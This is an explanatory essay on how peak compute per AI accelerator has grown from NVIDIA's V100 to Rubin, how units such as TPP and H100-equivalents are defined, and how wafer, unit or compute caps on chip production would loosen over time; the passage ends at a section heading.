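# How fast AI compute per chip, per wafer and per dollar grows, and what this does to a cap on chip production

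## From silicon wafer to AI accelerator: the units in which production can be counted

An AI accelerator, or AI chip, is a processor specialised for the huge amount of parallel arithmetic needed to train and run AI models. The best known are NVIDIA's graphics processing units (GPUs), Google's Tensor Processing Units (TPUs) and Amazon's Trainium. The research group Epoch AI estimates in *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) that the five largest designers had shipped roughly 20 million accelerators by late 2025.

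That number is a poor guide to computing power, because accelerators differ and keep getting faster. In the third quarter of 2026, Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, shipped roughly 800,000 of them, about 65% more than in the previous quarter. Epoch AI's *AI chips* estimates that the computing power of those shipments doubled, because the mix had shifted to stronger models. The average TPU shipped was therefore about 21% more powerful than in the previous quarter (2 ÷ 1.65).

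A government that fixed the number of AI chips produced would face the same gap, because the permitted computing power would still rise every year for as long as chips improved. How fast it rose would depend on which unit the government counted, and the possible units come from how factories make accelerators.

### From wafer start to sale

NVIDIA's H100, announced in 2022, is a convenient example. NVIDIA designs the circuit, and Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) manufactures it, as it does nearly all leading AI chips. Designing a cutting-edge chip takes a year or longer, according to Grunewald and Phenicie's *How AI Chips Are Made*. The designers work towards one process node, or generation of manufacturing technology, from the start, because the factory's design rules differ from node to node. A newer node generally fits more transistors, the switches that do the computing,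 into the same area. TSMC's node names (N7, N5, N3) look like sizes in nanometres but are better read as labels. The H100's process, for instance, is named 4N but belongs to the N5 family.

Production begins when the factory puts a wafer, a blank disc of very pure silicon 300 mm across, into the production line. This is called a wafer start. The factory coats the wafer with a light-sensitive chemical, shines ultraviolet light on it through a patterned plate, washes out part of the coating and etches the material underneath. It repeats this with another pattern for the next layer. After hundreds of steps, the wafer carries a grid of many copies of one circuit. Each copy is a rectangle of silicon called a die.

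The largest area a lithography machine can print in one exposure, called the reticle limit, is about 858 mm² today. The H100's die measures 814 mm² according to NVIDIA (2022), which is 95% of that limit. Putting much more silicon than that in one accelerator requires joining several dies.

A 300 mm wafer has an area of about 70,700 mm², equal to that of 86 H100 dies. The real number of usable dies is lower because rectangular dies leave gaps at the wafer's round edge and some dies have defects. Epoch AI, in the methodology of its dataset on chip components, puts the number of usable accelerator dies per wafer in the dozens. The yield is the share of dies that the maker can sell, including some with defects. The full H100 die has 144 processing blocks and the standard product uses 132 of them, so NVIDIA can switch off a few faulty blocks and still sell the die. Testing the dies and sawing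 the wafer apart takes one to four weeks.

The processor die also needs fast memory beside it. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) consists of stacked memory dies connected by vertical wiring; SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make most of it. TSMC uses a process called CoWoS (chip-on-wafer-on-substrate) to place the processor die and the HBM stacks side by side on a base layer whose fine wiring carries data between them. The finished assembly is called a package. The H100's package holds one processor die and six memory stacks, five of which are active and together provide 80 gigabytes. Other packages hold two or more processor dies, so the number of processor dies no longer equals the number of accelerators.

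Final tests follow, some at extreme temperatures and voltages, and then the accelerator goes onto a circuit board, into a server and to a customer. Epoch AI assumes that a processor wafer leaves the factory about ten weeks before the sale of the accelerators made from it, with a range of eight to fourteen weeks, and that packaging starts about eight weeks before the sale. The wafer enters the factory earlier still. The accelerators that customers receive in a quarter are therefore not made from the wafers that enter the factory in that quarter, and dividing one figure by the other during a rapid expansion gives a misleading ratio.

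### How much an accelerator can do

The usual measure of speed is FLOP/s, or floating-point operations per second, where each operation is one addition or multiplication of numbers that can have a fractional part. Peak FLOP/s is the most an accelerator can do at a stated number precision, with every arithmetic unit constantly busy. Real workloads run at only part of the peak. The H100's peak is 989 trillion operations per second at 16-bit precision. It has 528 matrix-multiplication units, so each contributes about 1.9 trillion.

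Precision is the number of bits (binary digits) that the chip uses for each number. With 8 bits instead of 16, each number takes half the memory and the H100 can process twice as many per second, but rounding is coarser. A chip's speed is therefore almost meaningless unless the precision is also given.

Rated speeds also come in dense and sparse versions. In a dense matrix, or table of numbers, most or all entries are non-zero. Qualcomm (2025) says the dense rating reflects how many multiply-and-add units a processor has available at a given precision. NVIDIA's chips can also skip zeros that fall in a suitable pattern, which doubles the rated speed without adding arithmetic units. NVIDIA's H100 product page lists 1,979 trillion operations per second at 16 bits and 3,958 trillion at 8 bits. According to the datasheet, both figures assume sparsity and are half as large without it.

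The H100's sparse speed at 16 bits and its dense speed at 8 bits are both 1,979 teraFLOP/s, so the two are easy to confuse. Comparisons between generations should use dense figures, because comparing one chip's sparse figure with another's dense figure gives a result that is off by a factor of two.

Regulators needed one number that works across precisions, and the United States settled on Total Processing Performance (TPP). The legal definition stands in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), a US export rule:

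TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the peak number of multiply-accumulate steps per second, in trillions. Each step multiplies two numbers and adds a third. The industry counts this as two operations, which is why the formula includes a factor of 2. In practice, TPP is the dense speed on the datasheet, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits. If a chip handles several formats, the highest result counts. The rule's main threshold, a TPP of 4,800, corresponds to 600 trillion operations per second at 8 bits or 300 trillion at 16. The calculation for the H100 is as follows.

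| H100 format | Dense speed (trillion operations per second) | Sparse speed | Dense speed × bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 989 | 1,979 | 15,824 |
| 8-bit | 1,979 | 3,958 | 15,832 |

The two results differ only by rounding, so the H100's TPP is about 15,800. Weighting by bits cancels the speed that a chip gains merely by using shorter numbers. If a successor were identical except that it could also handle 4-bit numbers at twice the 8-bit rate, its advertised top speed would double but its TPP would not change. Whether that is the right treatment depends on how much useful work AI developers can do with 4-bit numbers, which TPP doesn't measure. TPP remains the legal measure, and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) uses a TPP of 21,000 as one of its thresholds.

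The H100-equivalent, a more intuitive unit, expresses computing capacity as a number of H100s. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty, defines it as 989 trillion operations per second at 16 bits, or a TPP of 15,824. *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) compares chips by their highest rated speed at 8 bits or more. By that conversion, one H100 equals about 1.5 of Amazon's Trainium2 chips, so the 1.3 million Trainium2 chips it attributes to two large Amazon data centres come to nearly 870,000 H100-equivalents.

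The two definitions agree for the H100 and for any other chip whose speed doubles when the number of bits halves, but they disagree for other chips. A chip that does 989 trillion operations per second at 16 bits and runs no faster at 8 bits counts as one H100-equivalent under the draft treaty but only half of one in the sales data. Any figure in H100-equivalents therefore needs its performance measure stated next to it.

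### Three things to count

Some researchers who fear that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe want governments to limit the supply of AI hardware. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) propose production quotas with licences for chipmakers. They argue that fewer chips would leave less hardware for large unmonitored training runs and give regulators more time for safety evaluations. The industry's concentration makes such limits more plausible. The notes to a draft treaty on the website If Anyone Builds It put TSMC's share of the most advanced processor dies at around 90% and list the Dutch company ASML as the only maker of the most advanced lithography machines. The notes favour continued production under monitoring and mention a ban on new AI chips as an alternative if monitoring proves infeasible. Proposals also differ in the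 units they use. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals, four of which set thresholds, variously in total operations, operations per second or a number of H100s.

A yearly production limit could apply to wafer starts (a wafer cap), finished accelerators (a unit cap) or the total performance of everything produced (a compute cap), and each requires a different kind of inspection.

Wafers are large, few and hard to hide, and Al Ramiah and colleagues propose that chipmakers log every batch in a tamper-proof ledger. But the production lines that make AI chips also make phone processors, so a wafer cap aimed at AI would need a way to tell which wafers count toward it. Epoch AI estimates that factories worldwide completed about 1.1 million wafers on 3 nm and 5 nm processes in the last quarter of 2025, for all uses combined. The estimate covers completed wafers because it is based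 on TSMC's revenue from shipments. Checking how many wafers enter production would require access to the factory or its records.

Accelerators are easier to recognise, since current ones carry large amounts of HBM and specialised matrix units. However, a maker can weaken a unit cap by putting more silicon into each unit. A compute cap avoids this, but inspectors must establish the TPP of every accelerator model as well as the number produced.

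An example with invented round numbers shows how far the three units can diverge. A factory starts 10,000 wafers a year and gets 50 good dies from each. Its product has one die per package and performs exactly like an H100, so the factory makes 500,000 accelerators a year, or 500,000 H100-equivalents. Two years later the company brings out a product with two dies per package, each 1.5 times as fast as the old die, so one accelerator equals three H100s. Each wafer still yields 50 good dies. Suppose a law has frozen production at the old level in one of the three units, and the company produces as much as the law allows.

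| | Wafer starts | Accelerators | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old product | 10,000 | 500,000 | 500,000 |
| New product under a wafer cap | 10,000 | 250,000 | 750,000 |
| New product under a unit cap | 20,000 | 500,000 | 1,500,000 |
| New product under a compute cap | 6,667 | 166,667 | 500,000 |

Under the wafer cap, computing power rises by half even though the number of accelerators falls by half, which might look like a success to anyone watching sales figures. Under the unit cap, computing power triples. Half of that increase comes from putting two dies in each accelerator instead of one, which requires starting twice as many wafers and involves no technical progress. Only the compute cap keeps computing power from rising, and it does so by forcing the factory to run at two thirds of its former volume.

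### Growth rates and doubling times

To compare such changes over periods of different length, one converts them into a yearly rate. If performance is P1 at the start and P2 at the end, the yearly growth g is

g = (P2/P1)^(1/years) − 1

and the time in which performance doubles at that rate is

doubling time = ln 2 / ln(1 + g)

where ln is the natural logarithm. In the example, the computing power allowed under the unit cap went from 500,000 to 1,500,000 H100-equivalents in two years. The ratio is 3, its square root is 1.732, and g is 0.732, or about 73% a year. The doubling time is 0.693 ÷ 0.549, or 1.26 years, roughly 15 months. The wafer cap in the same example loosened by 22% a year, with a doubling time of 3.4 years. This yearly percentage is the erosion rate of a cap.

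Growth compounds, so dividing the total increase by the number of years overstates the annual rate. A tripling over two years is an increase of 200%, which this method would turn into 100% a year, but the true rate is 73%. The rate also depends on which dates are used, because companies often announce an accelerator many months before they ship it in volume. If the two products in the example had reached customers two and a half years apart instead of two, the same tripling would be growth of 55% a year.

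## Peak compute per accelerator from V100 to Rubin

NVIDIA's data-centre GPUs are the most convenient series for measuring growth per accelerator, because the company has published peak speeds for each generation in much the same form since 2017. NVIDIA introduced the V100 that year, its first GPU with Tensor Cores, the matrix-multiplication units that do most of the arithmetic in AI. The newest GPU is Rubin, which NVIDIA began to ship in 2026.

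Compute per accelerator means the peak dense speed of one package, at a stated number of bits, with the Tensor Cores running at the chip's highest rated clock speed. The definition specifies Tensor Cores because they are much faster than a chip's ordinary arithmetic units. At 16 bits, the A100 of 2020 reaches 312 teraFLOP/s (trillion operations per second) on its Tensor Cores but only 78 on its ordinary units, according to NVIDIA's description of the architecture. Speed also differs between versions of the same product. NVIDIA sells the H100 as a 700-watt module that does 989 teraFLOP/s at 16 bits, and as a card of 350 to 400 watts that does about 835. Starting from the card would give growth of 48% a year up to Rubin instead of 42%, because it compares a low-power product with a high-power one. The table therefore uses the modules that NVIDIA makes for its own server boards and racks.

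| Accelerator | Volume shipments from | Processor dies | 16-bit dense (teraFLOP/s) | 8-bit dense | 4-bit dense | TPP | Maximum power (watts) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V100 | 2017 | 1 | 125 | – | – | 2,000 | 300 |
| A100 | 2020 | 1 | 312 | 624 (integers) | 1,248 (integers) | 4,992 | 400 |
| H100 | 2022 | 1 | 989 | 1,979 | – | 15,832 | 700 |
| B200 | 2024–25 | 2 | 2,500 | 5,000 | 10,000 | 40,000 | 1,200 |
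| B300 | 2025 | 2 | 2,500 | 5,000 | 15,000 | 60,000 | 1,400 |
| Rubin | 2026 | 2 | 4,000 | 17,500 | 35,000 | 140,000 | 1,800 (assumed) |

The V100 figures come from NVIDIA (2019), the A100 figures from NVIDIA's datasheet, and the B200 figures from NVIDIA (2025). The B300's speed is NVIDIA's published total for a rack of 72 accelerators divided by 72, and its power figure comes from NVIDIA's technical description. The B200 and B300 figures are for the versions in NVIDIA's 72-GPU racks. The versions for eight-GPU servers are 10% slower, with a TPP of 36,000 for the B200 and 54,000 for the B300.

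Rubin's power is the least certain entry. NVIDIA's June 2026 datasheet gives no maximum, and 1,800 watts appears only as an assumption in a benchmark footnote. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly boosts Vera Rubin performance to ward hyperscalers off AMD Instinct* puts the rating at 2,300 watts, up from 1,800. At either figure, one Rubin draws at least six times as much power as one V100.

### Traps in the datasheets

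Dense 16-bit speed rose by 60% from the B200 to Rubin, from 2.5 to 4 petaFLOP/s (one petaFLOP/s is 1,000 teraFLOP/s). The datasheets show a 20% drop, from 5 to 4, because NVIDIA switched from listing speed with sparsity for Blackwell, the generation of the B200 and B300, to listing dense speed for Rubin.

Rubin's best-known figure is 50 petaFLOP/s at 4 bits, which both NVIDIA's product page and Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia details Rubin architectural optimizations for inference* mark as sparse. Up to the B200, the dense speed was half the sparse speed in every format. Rubin's dense speed is 35 petaFLOP/s rather than the 25 that halving would give, and the B300 reaches 20 sparse and 15 dense. A regulator who needs TPP would therefore have to get the dense figure from the maker. Using the sparse figure by mistake gives Rubin a TPP of 200,000 instead of 140,000, and growth since the H100 of 88%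 a year instead of 72%.

Even "8-bit" is ambiguous, because the A100's 8-bit figure in the table is for integers (whole numbers) and the later ones are for floating-point numbers. NVIDIA largely gave up on 8-bit integers with the B300. Its page for eight-GPU boards lists a sparse integer speed of 72,000 trillion operations per second for the B200 board and 3,000 trillion for the B300 board. One Rubin performs 250 trillion dense 8-bit integer operations per second, 40% of the A100's speed, so a cap indexed to that speed would count a Rubin as less than half an A100. TPP avoids this problem because it uses whichever format gives the highest result.

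### Growth at 16 bits and in TPP

In the nine years from V100 to Rubin, 16-bit speed rose from 125 to 4,000 teraFLOP/s, a factor of 32. That is growth of 47% a year, with a doubling time of 1.8 years. TPP rose from 2,000 to 140,000, a factor of 70, which is growth of 60% a year and a doubling time of about 1.5 years.

The gap between the two measures is wider starting from the H100. Over four years, 16-bit speed grew by a factor of 4.0, or 42% a year, and TPP by a factor of 8.8, or 72% a year. Between the V100 and the H100, both measures grew 51% a year. Growth has since been slower at 16 bits and much faster in TPP, so it isn't clear from peak speeds alone whether progress has slowed down or sped up.

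The two measures agreed for so long because the A100, H100 and B200 all double their speed each time the number of bits is halved, which keeps TPP at 16 times the 16-bit speed. The B200 therefore has about 2.5 times the H100's performance on either measure.

The B300 broke the pattern because NVIDIA raised its dense 4-bit speed by half, which took TPP from 40,000 to 60,000, but left its 8-bit and 16-bit speeds unchanged. Rubin departs from the pattern at 8 bits as well, where it runs 4.4 times as fast as at 16 bits instead of twice as fast. At the old ratio, its 4,000 teraFLOP/s at 16 bits would have come with 8,000 at 8 bits and a TPP of 64,000. Its actual TPP is 2.2 times that. The 8.8-fold gain in TPP since the H100 is therefore a 4.0-fold gain for every user multiplied by a 2.2-fold gain only for work at 8 bits or fewer.

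Whether a cap should count that extra 2.2 depends on how AI companies use the chips. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) reports that training moved from 32-bit to 16-bit numbers, and partly to 8-bit ones, between 2019 and 2025. NVIDIA reports that accuracy with its own 4-bit format is often within about 1% of 8-bit accuracy, and it markets Rubin's 35 petaFLOP/s at 4 bits as a training speed, though it is describing its own product. Still, training has been moving to shorter numbers for years, and a measure that counted only 16-bit performance would miss more than half of what Rubin offers a company that trains at 8 bits.

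This also affects the H100-equivalent, which the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues defines both as a 16-bit speed and as a TPP. A Rubin is worth 4.0 H100s by 16-bit speed and 8.8 by TPP, so a treaty that mentioned both would need a rule for which one governs. The gap is smaller for the B300, which is worth 2.5 H100s if only formats of 8 bits or more count, as in the sales data of You and colleagues, and 3.8 by TPP.

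The four-year growth rates are more sensitive to exact shipping dates than the nine-year ones. If volume shipments of the H100 and Rubin were three and a half years apart instead of four, growth at 16 bits would be 49% a year instead of 42%. If they were four and a half years apart, it would be 36%. The same half-year change in either direction would keep the nine-year rate between 44% and 50%. Starting from the A100 gives 53% a year at 16 bits and 74% in TPP. Gains between generations are uneven (16-bit speed more than tripled from the A100 to the H100 and did not change from the B200 to the B300), so a rate based on two or three generations can easily be off by several percentage points.

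Small revisions to the ratings matter much less. NVIDIA (2017) first rated the V100 at 120 teraFLOP/s and later raised this to 125, which changes the nine-year rate by less than a percentage point. NVIDIA still marks Rubin's specifications as preliminary.

### Other samples of chips

Six flagship products from one company may not represent the whole market. *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years* (Rahman, 2024) finds that 16-bit performance grew 36% a year across many accelerators. The underlying dataset from Epoch AI now covers more than 180 accelerators. It includes chips used to train notable AI models, chips that large cloud companies rent out for machine learning, and others clearly designed for machine learning.

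The weaker chips in the sample don't by themselves explain the lower growth rate. If every mid-range chip ran at half the speed of the best chip of its year, the trend line would be lower but just as steep. The growth rate is lower only if the best chips improve faster than the rest, or if the sample covers a different period or kind of arithmetic.

The kind of arithmetic probably matters a lot here. Rahman describes Tensor Cores and special number formats as improvements on top of the trend. In a 2023 study of 47 accelerators from 2010 to 2023, Epoch AI found that ordinary 32-bit speed doubled every 2.3 years. On the same chip, 16-bit arithmetic on Tensor Cores was on average about 8 times as fast as ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, and 8-bit integer arithmetic was about 13 times as fast. An eightfold gain is three doublings, which would take almost seven years at the 32-bit growth rate.

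That jump came with the introduction of Tensor Cores and can't happen again in the same way. The V100 already has them, so a series starting there excludes the jump. Starting a generation earlier would include it and give a much higher growth rate.

Pilz and colleagues get a higher figure than Rahman from a narrower sample. They studied 57 AI supercomputers that ranked among the ten fastest in the world when they opened, between 2019 and early 2025. Dense 16-bit speed per chip in these systems grew by a factor of 1.6 a year, with a 90% confidence interval of 1.5 to 1.7. They cite a factor of 1.38 for AI chips in general, and think the difference likely arises because leading supercomputers use leading chips.

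The 1.6 figure is based on what supercomputer owners had installed, and they upgrade in waves. In this dataset, V100s made up more than 90% of installed performance between 2019 and 2021, and H100s had passed half by July 2024. Comparing the systems at the two ends of the period gives a lower rate than the fitted line. In January 2019, the leading system with the most chips was Oak Ridge National Laboratory's Summit, which used only V100s. In March 2025 it was xAI's Colossus, which used H100s and H200s, two chips with the same peak speed. Peak speed per chip rose by a factor of 7.9 in a little over six years, or a factor of 1.4 a year. The fitted line is presumably steeper because the top systems stayed with the V100 for the first few years and then went through two generations quickly. For a limit on new production, the speed of newly made chips is the better guide, and 1.6 is closer to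 the top of the plausible range for 16-bit growth than to the middle.

### Is a two-die package one chip or two?

The V100, A100 and H100 each have one processor die, while the B200, B300 and Rubin each have two. Part of the growth in compute per accelerator therefore comes from adding a second die. Measuring compute per die removes that part.

| Period and measure | Growth per package | Per year | Growth per die | Per year |
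|---|---|---|---|---|
| V100 to Rubin, 16-bit | 32× | 47% | 16× | 36% |
| V100 to Rubin, TPP | 70× | 60% | 35× | 48% |
| H100 to Rubin, 16-bit | 4.0× | 42% | 2.0× | 19% |
| H100 to Rubin, TPP | 8.8× | 72% | 4.4× | 45% |

Counting compute per die instead of per package reduces the growth rate most at 16 bits since the H100, from 42% a year to 19%. Over those four years, adding a second die doubled the package's 16-bit speed, and all other improvements together doubled it again.

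There are good reasons to call the package one accelerator. In Blackwell, a link of 10 terabytes per second connects the two dies, and NVIDIA describes the result as a "unified single GPU". The dies share their cache (the fast memory on the silicon itself), programs address the pair as one device, and customers can't buy half a package. Counting packages would also be far easier for an inspector who opens a server than establishing what is inside each one.

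NVIDIA has switched between counting dies and counting packages as GPUs. In its product names, the number after "NVL" is the number of GPUs connected by NVLink. TweakTown's *NVIDIA GB300 'Blackwell Ultra' AI GPU* quotes the announcement of an "HGX B300 NVL16", a board with eight packages and sixteen dies. NVIDIA's current page lists the HGX B300 with eight GPUs. TechSpot reported on the Rubin rack as the NVL144, rated at 3.6 exaFLOP/s (3,600 petaFLOP/s) at 4 bits. NVIDIA now sells a rack with the same rating under the name NVL72 and counts 72 GPUs in it.

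The growth rate depends heavily on how GPUs are counted. The HGX B300 board has a dense 16-bit speed of 18 petaFLOP/s. Dividing that by sixteen, the GPU count in the board's 2025 product name, gives 1,125 teraFLOP/s per GPU. That is only 14% more than an H100, or about 4% growth a year over three years. Dividing by eight gives 2,250 teraFLOP/s per GPU, or 32% growth a year.

A cap that counts dies gives a company no advantage for putting more of them into each package, as NVIDIA did with Blackwell for commercial reasons. NVIDIA also can't make its dies much larger, because they are already about as large as the reticle limit allows. But a law would still have to define which dies count. The specification table on NVIDIA's Rubin page lists 12 "NVIDIA + HBM4 chips" in a single Rubin GPU, including the memory, so one Rubin could count as one chip, two or twelve, depending on the law's wording.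 A limit on dies would also penalise a company that builds its accelerators from many small dies, even if the total silicon area were the same.

The package is the more practical unit for a cap, provided that the law defines it by physical construction and not by product name. Compute per package has grown 42% a year since the H100 at 16 bits, or 72% a year in TPP, including the gain from the second die. Under a quota set in "GPUs" and applied by NVIDIA's own count, an HGX B300 board would have counted as sixteen units in March 2025 and would count as eight today.

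## Where the gains per accelerator came from

The second die accounts for one doubling of speed per accelerator. To find the others, it helps to write peak speed as a product of four quantities:

peak FLOP/s = dies per package × processing blocks per die × operations per block per clock cycle × clock speed

A processing block, which NVIDIA calls a streaming multiprocessor, is a small processor with its own matrix units, ordinary arithmetic units, instruction scheduler and fast local memory. A large die has roughly a hundred of these blocks. The clock is a regular electrical pulse that keeps the circuits in step. In each clock cycle, a block can complete a fixed number of operations, which depends on how much arithmetic hardware it contains. The clock speed is the number of cycles per second.

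According to NVIDIA (2017), the V100 has 80 blocks in use, each performing 1,024 operations per cycle, and a clock of 1,530 MHz (million cycles per second). Multiplying these gives 125.3 teraFLOP/s, close to the rated speed of 125. The table shows the same calculation for later generations, using dense 16-bit arithmetic.

| Accelerator | Dies | Blocks in use per die | Operations per block per cycle | Clock (MHz) | Product (teraFLOP/s) | Rated speed |
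|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V100 | 1 | 80 | 1,024 | 1,530 | 125 | 125 |
| A100 | 1 | 108 | 2,048 | 1,410 | 312 | 312 |
| H100 | 1 | 132 | 4,096 | 1,830 | 989 | 989 |
| B200 | 2 | 74 | 8,192 | 2,062 (inferred) | 2,500 | 2,500 |
| Rubin | 2 | 112 | 8,192 | 2,180 (inferred) | 4,000 | 4,000 |

The calculation has to use the Tensor Cores' clock speed, which can be lower than the advertised maximum. AnandTech's *NVIDIA Blackwell Architecture and B200/B100 Accelerators Announced* lists a boost clock of 1.98 GHz for the H100, which would give 1,071 teraFLOP/s, 8% too much. A post on NVIDIA's developer forum, *How to calculate the Tensor Core FP16 performance of H100?*, shows the same problem for a card version of the H100. The card's maximum clock is 1,755 MHz, but its rated 756 teraFLOP/s matches 114 blocks at the Tensor Core clock of 1,620 MHz.

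For the B200 and Rubin, the clock in the table is the rated 16-bit speed divided by the other three factors, so the four factors necessarily multiply to that speed. The other number formats are a better test. *NVIDIA Blackwell Platform* (Tirumala and Wong, 2024) gives the number of multiply-adds per block at each precision, and with those numbers a clock of 2,062 MHz also reproduces the B200's rated speeds at 8 and 4 bits.

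NVIDIA says Rubin doubles Tensor Core throughput per clock cycle, but the doubling seems to apply only at 8 and 4 bits, where it implies a plausible clock speed of 2,384 MHz. At 16 bits, it would imply about 1,090 MHz, roughly half the B200's clock speed, which isn't credible. Without the doubling, 16-bit speed at 2,384 MHz would be 4,375 teraFLOP/s, which NVIDIA may have rounded down to 4 petaFLOP/s. If so, 16-bit speed has grown 45% a year since the H100, rather than 42%.

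### What changed at each step

| Step | Dies | Blocks per die | Operations per block per cycle | Clock | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V100 to A100 | 1 | 1.35 | 2 | 0.92 | 2.5 |
| A100 to H100 | 1 | 1.22 | 2 | 1.30 | 3.2 |
| H100 to B200 | 2 | 0.56 | 2 | 1.13 | 2.5 |
| B200 to Rubin | 1 | 1.51 | 1 | 1.06 | 1.6 |
| V100 to Rubin | 2 | 1.40 | 8 | 1.42 | 32 |

A factor of 32 is five doublings. Three came from more arithmetic per block, one from the second die, and one from more blocks and a faster clock combined.

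The A100 ran at a lower clock speed than the V100, so its gain came entirely from having more blocks and doing more in each block per clock cycle. The H100 improved on every count except the number of dies. NVIDIA (2022) attributes the H100's gain to 22% more blocks, a doubling of each block's matrix speed, a clock about 1.3 times as fast, and another doubling from the new 8-bit format. Together these make it roughly six times as fast as the A100, but the last doubling comes from comparing the H100 at 8 bits with the A100 at 16.

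Some of the 22% came from using more of each die. NVIDIA switched on 108 of the 128 blocks on the A100 die and 132 of the 144 on the H100 die. The total number of blocks on the die rose by only 12.5%.

The B200 shows that gains per block can be misleading. Each of its blocks does twice as much arithmetic per cycle as an H100 block, but each die has 74 active blocks instead of 132, so arithmetic per die per cycle rose by just 12%. NVIDIA had mostly rearranged the same amount of arithmetic into fewer, larger blocks. Multiplying the number of active blocks by the arithmetic per block avoids this problem, and shows that a Rubin die does 11.2 times as much per cycle as a V100.

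### Why matrix units get more from each transistor

Each Tensor Core in the V100 multiplies two 4×4 matrices and adds a third to the result. Each of the 16 entries in the product takes four multiply-adds, so the whole operation takes 64, and the Tensor Core completes that many per clock cycle.

Ordinary arithmetic units can do the same calculation, but they handle each multiply-add separately, reading three numbers from the registers (the small memories next to the arithmetic units) and writing one back. The 64 multiply-adds therefore take 192 reads and 64 writes. The Tensor Core reads the three tables once, which is 48 numbers, and writes 16. It uses each number from the first two tables in four multiplications.

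Matrix units also need fewer instructions. NVIDIA (2020) reports that one matrix instruction for 64-bit numbers on the A100 replaces eight ordinary ones on the V100, which saves instruction fetches, scheduling and register reads. The circuitry for these steps uses transistors and energy but does no arithmetic, so a matrix unit can devote more of its circuitry to multiplying. According to Modal's *GPU Glossary*, handling more data per instruction cuts power requirements dramatically.

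The V100's predecessor, the P100, had no Tensor Cores. It reached 21.2 teraFLOP/s at 16 bits with 15.3 billion transistors, or 1.4 teraFLOP/s per billion transistors. The V100 reached 1.5 per billion on its ordinary units and 5.9 on its Tensor Cores. Nearly all of the fourfold improvement per transistor therefore came from the Tensor Cores, which occupy only part of the die. NVIDIA describes the area and power they use as modest.

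Peak figures slightly overstate the gain from Tensor Cores. NVIDIA put the V100's peak at up to 12 times the P100's 32-bit speed, but measured a gain of a little over 9 times in its own test of matrix multiplication.

Larger matrices increase the advantage. Multiplying two n-by-n matrices takes n³ multiply-adds but only about 3n² input numbers. With n = 4 that is 64 multiply-adds from 48 inputs, and with n = 8 it is 512 from 192, twice as many per input. NVIDIA has therefore built larger Tensor Cores. Each one did 64 multiply-adds per cycle at 16 bits in the V100, 256 in the A100, 512 in the H100 and 1,024 in the B200. Over the same period the number of Tensor Cores per block fell from eight to four. Rubin is 32 times as fast as the V100 but has only 1.4 times as many Tensor Cores (896 against 640).

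Larger units also need more data at once, so NVIDIA let more of the chip share the same data. In the V100, eight threads (parallel streams of instructions) worked together on one matrix operation. According to NVIDIA, this grew to 128 threads in the H100, and two neighbouring blocks can share inputs in the B200 and B300.

This speedup is limited to matrix multiplication. Between the V100 and Rubin, the speed of ordinary 32-bit arithmetic rose from 15.7 to 130 teraFLOP/s, a factor of 8.3, or 26% a year. Epoch AI similarly estimates that raw operations per second grew about 20% a year across more than 100 accelerators.

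Language models need some of this other arithmetic too. Their attention step, which weighs how relevant each piece of text is to the others, calculates many exponentials. A B200 can do 5 trillion of these per second, 11% more than an H100's 4.5 trillion, but it multiplies matrices 2.5 times as fast. NVIDIA then doubled the exponential rate in the B300 to relieve the bottleneck.

### Transistor density and silicon area

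Most of the extra arithmetic needed extra transistors. Rubin has 336 billion of them, 16 times as many as the V100.

| Accelerator | TSMC process | Transistors (billions) | Processor area (mm²) | Transistors per mm² (millions) | 16-bit teraFLOP/s per billion transistors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V100 | 12 nm | 21.1 | 815 | 26 | 5.9 |
| A100 | N7 | 54.2 | 826 | 66 | 5.8 |
| H100 | 4N | 80 | 814 | 98 | 12.4 |
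| B200 | 4NP | 208 | 1,600–1,716 | 121–130 | 12.0 |
| Rubin | N3P | 336 | 1,600–1,716 (assumed) | 196–210 | 11.9 |

Tirumala and Wong put the B200's processor area at more than 1,600 mm², and it cannot exceed 1,716 mm², the area of two dies at the reticle limit. The same range is assumed for Rubin because NVIDIA describes its dies as reticle-limited too. *NVIDIA Rubin GPUs Bring 10x Increase in Agentic AI Performance Versus Blackwell* (Mujtaba, 2026) is the source for the manufacturing process.

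The sixteenfold increase in transistors came from about twice the area and eight times the density, which grew by about 26% a year. Larger individual dies contributed almost nothing, because the V100's die was already close to the maximum size. AnandTech's *NVIDIA Volta Unveiled* described it as the biggest GPU that NVIDIA could get away with.

Transistor density rose unevenly, by a factor of 2.5 from the V100 to the A100, then 1.5 to the H100, roughly 1.3 to the B200 and 1.6 to Rubin. The B200 gained least because its 4NP process is a refinement of the H100's rather than a new node. NVIDIA also went from one die to two with the B200. Without the second die, it would have been only 26% faster than the H100 at 16 bits.

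Speed per transistor, in the last column, doubled once, with the H100, and has otherwise hardly changed. The 32-fold gain at 16 bits is therefore also 2 (area) × 8 (density) × 2 (speed per transistor). NVIDIA could make the matrix units so much bigger mainly because TSMC fit more transistors into the same area, and cleverer design contributed less than the eightfold gain per block suggests.

Even the doubling with the H100 came only partly from design. A faster clock, which NVIDIA credits to the new manufacturing process, contributed a factor of 1.3, and more arithmetic per transistor in each cycle contributed the remaining factor of about 1.65. Measured by TPP, speed per transistor has risen more, by a factor of 4.4 since the V100, because Rubin offers additional speed at 8 and 4 bits.

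### Shorter numbers

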